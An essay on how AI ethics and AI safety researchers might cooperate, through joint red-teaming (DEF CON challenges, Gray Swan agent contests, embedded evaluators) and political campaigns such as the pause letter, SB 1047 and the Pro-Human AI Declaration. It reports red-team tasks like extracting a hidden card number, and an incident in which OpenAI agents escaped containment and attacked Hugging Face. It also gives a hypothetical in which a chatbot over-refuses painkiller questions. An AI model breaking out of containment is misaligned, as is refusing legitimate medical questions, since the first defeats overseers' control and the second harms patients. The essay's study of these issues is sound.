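The most concrete proposal for cooperation is for the two fields to test AI systems together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest "joint red-teaming across paradigms" as a way for opponents to disagree productively, and ask whether cross-disciplinary consortia could produce researchers who know both fields well. Both fields already study red-teaming. Members of a joint team could disagree about superintelligence as long as they agreed on what counts as a failure, though that agreement can be hard to reach.

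### How red-teaming works

By the 1960s, the US military was using the term "red team" when it modelled how the Soviet Union might behave. In AI red-teaming, the organisers first choose which harm to look for, who will look for it and how much access the testers get. The testers probe the system, judges score the results, and somebody reports the failures and repairs them. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compiled questions for organisers to answer at each stage. These include which version of the model they are testing and with which safeguards, how much risk is acceptable, what their team might overlook, who will see the report, and who has to fix the problem.

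A red team's findings depend largely on early choices, such as who does the testing, how much time they have and which version of the model they get. Feffer and colleagues looked at six exercises, most of them run by AI companies. Crowds with little time kept returning to harms that were easy to produce and left harder ones untested. Specialists had more time and sometimes got a version of the model without safeguards. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour found.

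An auditor checks a system against a stated standard and often wants to know how frequently it fails in normal use, whereas a red team looks for failures by any route it can find. If red-teamers make a model misbehave in 30 of 1,000 attempts, that doesn't mean it fails 3 percent of its users, because they were trying to break it. If they find nothing, the model may still have failures they missed.

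### What each field would bring

AI ethics researchers have traditionally audited products that people already use. Buolamwini and Gebru, for example, tested commercial facial-recognition systems and published the results, which put pressure on the companies. Ethics researchers also recruit people affected by a system because those people know which stereotypes to look for. AI safety researchers concentrate on dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or knowledge of biological weapons. They need experts to judge whether an answer would help an attacker, and they want access before release, while the company can still hold the model back.

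They also have different reasons to publish or withhold details. A full account of biased advice helps the people it harmed, but explaining how a model helped with a weapon could help somebody build one.

Each tradition fills a gap in the other. A practitioner interviewed for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) said that "nobody knows how to red-team for normal users", who come to harm without attacking anything. Safety researchers have a similar difficulty. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very hard to learn much from test results about a model outside the settings of the test. This gives safety researchers a good reason to want audits after release as well.

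### DEF CON, August 2023

The best-known public exercise took place at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised it with White House support. In Mislove (2023), *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, the White House science office described it as the first public assessment of its kind. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI provided the models. The 2,244 participants included 220 students whom SeedAI had flown in from 18 states.

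*AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants had 50 minutes at a time to attempt any of 21 tasks, which the organisers had grouped under the principles of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The contest awarded points for exposing both computer security flaws and discrimination. One task was to get a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, and another was to get it to say that some group of people was worth less than others. KQED reported that showing bias against a group earned 50 points, while a false claim about a historical figure earned 20.

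Judges accepted about half of the submissions. Friedler and colleagues counted more than 1,000 submissions for each task, or over 21,000 in all, but the organisers' *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* lists 17,469 conversations. Perhaps participants submitted some conversations for more than one task.

According to the final report's summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the most successful attempts were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. People who mention their opinions or personal details may get the answer they want to hear without meaning to manipulate the model. The models usually matched the harmfulness of what a user wrote, and in a few cases calmed things down. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, who co-wrote the report, told ITPro Today that companies and their critics should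 perhaps worry less about elaborate hacks and more about chatbots that confirm people's misconceptions, a conclusion that would suit many ethics researchers.

The exercise couldn't show which company's model was safest. The data didn't identify the companies, and some had supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied products with extra layers of protection. Some of the report's authors worked for Cohere and Google, whose models were in the test, though they say they did the analysis independently. Because the organisers had fixed the tasks in advance, participants couldn't discover dangers that the organisers hadn't thought of, and some felt that the exercise therefore wasn't red-teaming.

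### Exercises since then

The 2024 contest at DEF CON dealt with the last problem by accepting reports of any behaviour outside a model's documented purpose. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that 495 people filed 200 reports on one open model and earned $7,400 in bounties. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) found the contest less flashy and more procedural than the first one. AI Village then planned a third edition online.

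Other organisers have mostly followed either the AI ethics tradition or the AI safety one. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a challenge in Singapore to find cultural bias across nine countries and languages, and an American pilot, open to any adult resident, that enrolled 457 people to test three models. On the safety side, Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing company Gray Swan ran a month-long contest in spring 2025 to make AI agents do any of 44 harmful things. Gray Swan (2025) reports 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, 62,000 successes and $171,800 in prizes.

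That is a success rate of 3.4 percent, compared with about half at DEF CON. The difference doesn't show that models had become safer, because Gray Swan counted every attempt, while the DEF CON judges saw only those participants chose to submit.

In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its red-teaming contest, with $300,000 in prizes for getting past the safeguards of AI agents (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). In December the company opened the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public website with 17 benchmarks covering chemical and biological risks as well as bias. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these public tests itself and has full editorial control, but it also sells private tests to AI companies and developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia. The site should make it easier to see results for both kinds of risk, though it doesn't require the people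 who design the tests to meet.

The recent exercise closest to joint work is probably *RedVox* (2026), in which 52 researchers from seven European institutions tested speech models in five languages for both unsafe answers and stereotypes. They were volunteers from research institutions, a much narrower group than the crowd at DEF CON.

### A medical chatbot

Suppose a hospital wants to test a chatbot that advises patients. A joint team might look for unequal advice and for dangerous instructions, such as how to poison somebody. The two halves would work differently:

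| Stage | Unequal advice | Dangerous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Patients from groups that often get worse care, with a statistician | Toxicologists, pharmacists and security specialists |
| Access | The version patients will use | The same version, plus one without safeguards |
| Score | Difference between otherwise identical cases | Whether an answer would really help a poisoner |
| Report | Published in full | Published in outline, with details for the company and a regulator |

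The ethics half of the team writes 400 pairs of messages describing the same chest pain, one from a lawyer and one from a cleaner. The chatbot tells the lawyer to go to hospital in 340 cases and the cleaner in 300. There is no medical reason for the difference, so the team can call it a failure. If the pairs had differed by sex, doctors might have argued about how much of the gap was justified, and the team would have needed to agree on a standard before judging the result. The safety half makes 500 attempts to get answers that a poisoner could use and succeeds three times. Each of the three answers needs fixing, even though they come from only 0.6 percent of the attempts.

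The two halves could share the software that records conversations, the doctors who judge the answers, and the hospital's information about its patients. They would gain most by sharing the retest. Suppose the company fixes the chatbot by making it refuse most questions about strong painkillers. The safety specialists repeat their 500 attempts, get no dangerous answers and are satisfied. But people with sickle-cell disease, most of whom in the United States are Black, often need those painkillers, and the chatbot now answers only 60 of every 100 questions they ask about their medicine, down from 95.

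The ethics researchers would have missed this if they had tested only the earlier version. A joint team could ask for a different fix, perhaps one that passes such questions to a pharmacist.

### Objections

A red team can only test what it is allowed to see, and companies decide most of that. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes a global network of universities and regional experts that Microsoft has set up. The network widens the range of testers, but Microsoft still runs it. Singh and colleagues add that public events only let people test systems that companies have already built. This matters more to ethics researchers, because many of them would ask whether the hospital should use a chatbot at all, and sending it test messages can't answer that question.

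Critics also fear that testing will replace accountability. Feffer and colleagues say that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". Friedler and colleagues think it works well for flaws everyone can recognise, such as a leaked card number, but badly when people disagree about what counts as a flaw, as they do with fairness. They want companies to use it alongside outside audits, public consultation and regulation. A patient who got bad advice needs somewhere to complain and perhaps compensation, which a red team cannot provide.

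The voluntary accord that executives of six AI companies signed in September 2026 gives this fear some support. The companies promised to work with outside evaluators, and NPR took the document as a sign that no regulation was coming for now. But Trump had already opposed regulation, so the promise of testing may not have prevented a law.

Testing can also hurt the testers. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), people from South Korea's provincial universities tried to get chatbots to express stereotypes about their own group. They became more distressed and more conscious of stigma, and thought less well of their group. This is a serious problem for the ethics tradition, which wants affected people to take part. Pay and the right to stop at any time would help. Organisers could also let affected people choose what to test and judge the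 summarised results, while someone else sends the messages. For example, someone who isn't a cleaner could type the message about the cleaner's chest pain. But outsiders would probably miss some insults that a member of the group would notice.

Finally, a joint team may neglect concerns that fall outside "safety". *RedVox* treats stereotypes separately from safety because safety policies often leave them out. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, based on 22 interviews with people who design and evaluate test data, reports that their ideas of risk lead them to overlook the context in which people use a model. If a joint team had 30 days for testing, a company worried about weapons might use 28 of them to test for weapons risks. The ethics researchers would then have lent their name to what was mainly a safety test. They could guard against this by insisting on their own budget and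 the right to publish independently.

### Consortia, debates and embedded evaluators

The US government has tried a consortium, though not quite the kind that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have in mind. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) describes a group of more than 200 organisations, including companies, academics and civil society, assembled by the US standards agency NIST. One of its jobs was to help write guidelines for red-teaming, which is very different from testing a model together. The work came from Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025.

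Nobody appears to have tried red-teaming as a structured debate between the two camps. It could be fairly simple. A safety researcher might predict that an agent will break into a forbidden file in at least 10 of 100 runs, and a sceptic that it never will unless the instructions push it to. They would have to agree beforehand on the instructions for the agent and any human testers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) is about how instructions frame testers' work, so the instructions could easily decide the result.

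Companies have gone furthest by embedding outside evaluators in their own offices. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the access its own risk assessors have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people there for four months, and OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised.

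Both companies chose their own evaluators. Anthropic also named Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group, and is paying it for the work. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

These arrangements are an advance for AI safety, but they are not joint work. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, and the non-profit SecureBio is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons. Neither company seems to have invited anyone to study discrimination or the treatment of data workers from the inside. Anthropic could invite such studies without a new procedure, because it already plans three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish, a condition many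 ethics researchers would refuse. Those at the middle level can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. The middle level would probably be enough for a study of unequal medical advice.

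## Political alliances in practice

AI safety groups have started or backed most of the big campaigns to restrict AI since 2023. The table lists seven that tested who else would join them.

| Campaign | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training the largest models for six months | No company paused |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Have the risk taken seriously | Wide attention, no obligations |
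| EU AI Act, 2023–24 | Binding rules for general-purpose models | Law |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Safety duties for the largest models | Governor's veto, then a weaker law in 2025 |
| Fight over state AI laws, 2025 | Stop Congress from overriding them | Senate victory, 99 to 1, then a hostile executive order |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence for now | No prohibition |
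| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | 33 principles for governing AI | A large assembly in September, but no law by then |

### Two statements in 2023

The Future of Life Institute's letter asked AI companies to pause for six months. The passage quoted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) says that the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies don't act quickly. During the pause, the companies and independent experts were to agree on shared safety protocols.

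The letter cited the "Stochastic Parrots" paper in its support, which annoyed Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who wrote it. On 31 March they published a reply through Gebru's institute (DAIR, 2023). They accept some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, and agree that unelected technology executives shouldn't make decisions about AI and that it is "time to act". But they say that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadow these points, and that the letter addresses none of the harm already under way, such as exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power.

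They wanted a law requiring companies to disclose their training data and model architectures and to take responsibility for their products' output. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as migrants facing automated border controls and artists whose work the companies had taken. The letter asked for audits and for liability when AI causes harm, so the two lists of demands overlapped a good deal. They objected mostly to the letter's account of the danger and to the organisation behind it, which they called longtermist and associated with a future of "radically enhanced posthumans".

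Their objection that a footnote calls eugenics only "potentially catastrophic" seems unfair, because the letter was listing technologies that society had rightly stopped. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". This is a better objection, because nobody can verify a pause without a definition.

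The Future of Life Institute's funding made the critics more suspicious. The Musk Foundation had given the institute about $4.2 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Some signatures on the letter were also fake, including those of Yann LeCun and Xi Jinping, and the institute then began to verify new signatories. The companies kept training their models despite the letter.

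The one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it because it committed them to no specific action. The Center for AI Safety, which issued the statement, later described it, fairly, in *AI Safety Newsletter 65* as "acknowledging AI extinction risks". None of the researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots" signed it.

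The executives' signatures got the sentence onto front pages, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in a speech that September. The signatures also helped the critics, since Gebru would expect an industry advertising its own power to sign a warning that committed it to nothing.

### Laws in Brussels and Sacramento

The 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act regulated AI by its use, such as hiring or policing. A general-purpose model has no single use, so its maker might have escaped most of the duties. The Future of Life Institute lobbied to close this gap. In April 2023, a few weeks after rejecting the pause letter, Gebru joined more than 50 experts and institutions in a policy brief to ask lawmakers not to exempt general-purpose AI. Both camps wanted lawmakers to change the same part of the bill, though they hadn't formed an alliance.

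In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead. The compromise in December gave something to both AI ethics and AI safety advocates. All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations are presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and their providers must also evaluate them, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents. The threshold is a crude measure of danger, but regulators can count operations, which answers Mitchell's objection to the pause letter. Human rights groups such as Amnesty International still thought the Act gave the police too much freedom to use facial recognition.

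California's SB 1047 addressed only the safety side's concerns. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required their developers to take precautions against mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety's political arm, the youth group Encode and a Californian affiliate of the Economic Security Project, which campaigns on economic inequality. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Mozilla raised concerns about its effect on openly released models. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

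The coalition was strong enough to get the bill through both houses. One reason Governor Gavin Newsom gave for his veto was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for critical decisions or in risky settings. Many AI ethics researchers would make the same objection to a licence for large models. Newsom may have had other reasons, since the companies lobbied hard and are important to California's economy. Still, he couldn't have raised this objection to a bill that also covered automated decisions, though such a bill would probably have gained new opponents among employers and insurers. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. It dropped most of what the companies had disliked, and Anthropic endorsed it.

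### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies lobbied for the ban, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed it. Other opponents included 40 state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors, child-safety groups, unions, Steve Bannon, the AI Now Institute (a leading critic of the industry from the ethics side) and AI safety groups such as Encode.

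The coalition's members had different laws to protect. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee cared about her state's law against imitating musicians' voices, while Encode cared about catastrophic risk. Blackburn agreed with Senator Ted Cruz on a shorter ban with exemptions for children's safety and artists, which might have split the coalition by satisfying some of its members. But child-safety groups and others said the exemptions were too weak, and she withdrew from the agreement. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

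AI campaigners can't take all the credit, because governors and attorneys general dislike losing powers to Washington on any subject, and senators listen to them. The coalition won again in December 2025, when Congress left a similar measure out of the annual defence bill. Within days Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. The order couldn't repeal state laws, but it didn't need a vote in Congress, so the coalition couldn't stop it by persuading senators.

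### From superintelligence to "pro-human" principles

The Future of Life Institute's next statement, which sounds more drastic than a pause, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Bannon among the first signatories. In a newsletter soon after the release, the institute counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had signed the sentence about extinction in 2023, did not sign this statement.

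The institute then looked for allies who had other concerns. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), an article from The Verge reposted by the Institute for Family Studies, describes how about 90 people gathered at a Marriott in New Orleans in January 2026 without knowing who else was coming. Church leaders and conservative academics joined union officials and people who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president. The meeting resulted in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which has 33 principles.

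The declaration's own list of signatories, as it stood in May 2026, includes these groups:

- Labour: the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA.
- Child safety: Parents RISE!, the Heat Initiative, David's Legacy Foundation and the Blessed Mother Family Foundation.
- Religion: the Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association and Faith Matters. Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, signed as an individual.
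- Consumer and civic groups: Public Citizen, Common Cause and the Tech Oversight Project.
- AI safety: the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI and Encode. One organisation with effective altruism in its name signed, Effective Altruism Estonia.

Fewer signatories come from the AI ethics side. They include the Center for AI and Digital Policy, Globaia, which published the guide to TESCREAL, and Meredith Whittaker, who had called existential risk a "ghost story" three years earlier. DAIR, AI Now and the four "Stochastic Parrots" authors are not on the list. They may have refused, or the organisers of the secret meeting may never have asked them.

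The four authors' absence is odd, because the declaration includes much of what they asked for in 2023. It would make developers liable for defects, require labels on synthetic content, let people delete their personal data from training sets and forbid AI systems from claiming experiences they lack. The preamble also condemns an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a working draft from the Future of Life Institute, credits that preamble to the institute, which the four had accused of wanting such a future.

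The declaration seems to have won so many signatures partly by leaving things out. It doesn't contain the word "extinction", which presumably made it easier for Whittaker to sign beside Bengio and Max Tegmark. It also doesn't mention discrimination, racial bias, or the people who label data and filter violent text. Conservatives might have refused to sign a principle about racial bias, though there is no public record of anyone proposing one. An ethics researcher could reasonably complain that the declaration left out the ethics side's main subject, while safety advocates gave up only the word "extinction" and kept their main demand, a ban on superintelligence.

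Some signatures also mean less than others. Several names appear twice, about twenty of the individuals are staff or co-founders of the Future of Life Institute, and one signatory describes himself as a 12-year-old boy worried about the species. The Project Liberty Institute signed but added that the provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration". Legislators would have to work out those details, and the signatories would probably start to disagree at that point.

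### Sanders and Bannon on the same stage

Some disagreed in public six months later. On 15 September 2026, a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington for nearly 300 people. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that the audience included clergy from several denominations and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. The day before the assembly, Curi (2026) announced in *Scoop* that Coxon would take part.

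Sanders said he would introduce a bill with Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence permanently, which goes further than the declaration. He also wanted Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a pause. Bannon, who spoke next, said "We're not doomers" and demanded that America cut off China's access to its chips and expel Chinese nationals from AI laboratories. He also favoured a national regulator and slower development, according to KBIA.

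Supporters of both programmes want a regulator and dislike technology executives, but they conflict over China. A treaty needs Chinese inspectors, or at least Chinese officials who trust American promises, while Bannon wants to end nearly all contact with China. Expelling researchers because of their nationality would also alienate anyone in AI ethics who studies discrimination, and perhaps many people in AI safety, a field with plenty of Chinese researchers.

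Congress did little at first. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies should police their own safety and that a moratorium would let China win. The AI bill that the House was about to vote on that week was meant to protect households from higher electricity prices caused by data centres. The measure closest to passing therefore dealt with a present harm, as people who think extinction is a poor subject for legislation would expect.

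The same strain exists inside smaller organisations. Spitfire News describes a meeting of Humans First, which signed the declaration, where three organisers with left-wing backgrounds spoke to a mostly liberal audience. A fourth organiser, Joe Allen, who voted for Trump and used to report for Bannon's podcast, sat in the back corner. The four may be able to work together as long as they don't have to choose a candidate.

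### The argument for a mass movement

By spring 2026 some safety advocates had concluded that they needed far more people. Transformer described a protest outside Anthropic's office in March that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, nearly all white and mostly men. Some of their demands made awkward slogans, such as that chief executives should commit to a pause if everyone else does. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, said that those most affected by AI had no voice in the field. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs a non-profit about extinction risk, said, "I think we have to take side roads to get to the destination." He wanted to reach people through their worries about children, jobs and data centres.

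Popular language has its own dangers. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to run its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the words. A speaker who hedges everything won't draw a crowd, but an organisation that depends on its standing with experts can't easily employ someone who talks as Sherman did.

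Advocates have begun to organise. PauseAI US invited volunteers to Washington in April 2026 for its first national conference on grassroots lobbying, with visits to congressional offices. *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in five states. Leading the Future, the AI industry's network of political action committees, had reported raising more than $75 million.

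Later events only partly support the case for a movement. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book on extinction with Eliezer Yudkowsky, as saying that lawmakers' attention used to be hard to get. In September Soares went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six turned up with questions. Their interest followed a break-in by AI agents and the resignation of a worried insider, rather than a march by thousands of constituents. A movement might still be needed to keep them interested once the news changes.

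### A sceptic and the Hugging Face attack

Ed Zitron, a writer who thinks the AI boom is a financial bubble, is not an AI safety advocate. Zitron (2026), in *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands*, says that Coxon's warnings are specious and that AI can't do what Coxon fears. He complains that Coxon said nothing about people whom ChatGPT had allegedly coached towards suicide, or about data-centre gas turbines that pollute Black neighbourhoods. He thinks that describing the Hugging Face attack as the work of an unstoppable force leaves "no real responsibility for anyone involved". He sees the models as badly programmed software running on large companies' computers.

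Someone who believes that should want more than anybody to see the companies held to account. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and how the attack differs from the Morris worm, a program released by a student in 1988 that disabled thousands of computers. He adds that there would have been an international crisis if the model had been Chinese.

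The student put his program on the internet on purpose, whereas OpenAI meant to keep its agents contained. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) points out that one section of the act requires only recklessness about the damage. But the same section requires that somebody intentionally entered a computer without permission. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the agents' intention counts as OpenAI's, or that OpenAI's own conduct was enough.

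Civil cases may be easier. Mowshowitz reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, one of the declaration's signatories, has sued OpenAI over the attack. California's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. Mowshowitz had seen nobody from the companies or the safety community object to the commission's inquiry. He also quotes a blogger who watched a Senate hearing on rogue AI and thought every senator there wanted much harsher liability for developers.

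Liability suits a broad alliance because the allies don't have to agree about superintelligence. Zitron and a safety researcher can both want OpenAI to pay, even if Zitron thinks it was careless with ordinary software and the researcher thinks it lost control of something much more dangerous. But courts act after the damage is done, which is fine for Zitron but doesn't help someone who fears a catastrophe that would leave no one alive to sue.

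### What voters say about slowing AI

The declaration's sponsors say the public is on their side. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely American voters on 19 and 20 February 2026 and asked them to choose between opposing statements. The results were strikingly even across subjects:

| Position | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Protect children from manipulative AI | 73% |
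| Make AI companies legally responsible for harms | 72% |
| Prohibit superintelligence until it is proven safe | 69% |

A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 3 points, so the public hardly distinguished between the three. But the respondents came from web panels, and the institute was testing its own principles. Respondents who must choose between prohibiting superintelligence and an unattractive alternative may pick the prohibition without having thought about it before. The institute had found something similar in 2025. A forum member commenting on plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, quotes a poll in which 64 percent wanted superhuman AI held back until it was proven safe and only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development.

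Later polls had similar results. Mowshowitz passes on a report that nearly eight in ten Americans want to slow or stop AI development, but the report came from the betting site Polymarket and doesn't name the pollster. He also quotes David Shor, a Democratic pollster, who found that 80 percent of voters thought widespread job losses were likely within ten years. Large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even after being reminded about competition with China. This counts against Johnson's account of public opinion, though not necessarily of China.

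Shor said that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one September week as in the whole previous year. It still ranked in the lower half of his list of issues, about level with crime. That helps to explain how a policy with 69 percent support can make no progress, since a legislator loses few votes by ignoring something that people favour but rarely think about. It also explains why existential risk could rank last in an earlier poll comparing people's worries about AI, because a voter can readily support prohibiting superintelligence and still care more about losing a job.

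### When alliances hold

The record supports the idea that alliances hold best when they only have to stop something. The coalition against the ban on state laws was probably the broadest of all, and it won twice in Congress, once by a Senate vote and once when the measure was left out of a bill. Its members never had to write a law together, and Blackburn's compromise shows how easily an offer of exemptions might have divided them. But Congress blocks most proposals, so a defensive campaign has an advantage regardless of how united its members are. The executive order also shows that a defensive alliance can win in Congress and still face the same threat a few days later.

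Laws that impose duties on developers have also passed, including the EU's rules and SB 53. In Brussels, the two camps achieved this by lobbying separately, which perhaps worked better because neither camp had to endorse the other's view of the future.

Framing most visibly hindered cooperation in 2023, when the "Stochastic Parrots" authors rejected the pause letter despite sharing some of its practical demands. The 2026 declaration had the same organiser but used different language, and it attracted unions, churches and at least one prominent critic of extinction warnings. This suggests that funding is less of an obstacle than the dispute over the letter implied, at least for groups outside AI research. Either framing or funding could explain DAIR's absence from the declaration.

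Company involvement can help or hurt a campaign. Executives' signatures made the extinction statement famous but easy to distrust. Anthropic's cautious approval of SB 1047 didn't save the bill, but its support for SB 53, a milder bill, may have helped. Every campaign that asked the leading companies to stop building something has failed so far, regardless of who joined it.

Seven famous campaigns are a small and biased sample. Nobody has counted the bills that died in committee because two groups couldn't agree on the wording, or the coalitions that broke up before they had a name. Sanders and Casar's bill would be a better test than another declaration, because its supporters would have to vote for the same text, and Bannon's allies in Congress would have to decide whether they dislike the AI companies more than they dislike a treaty with China.
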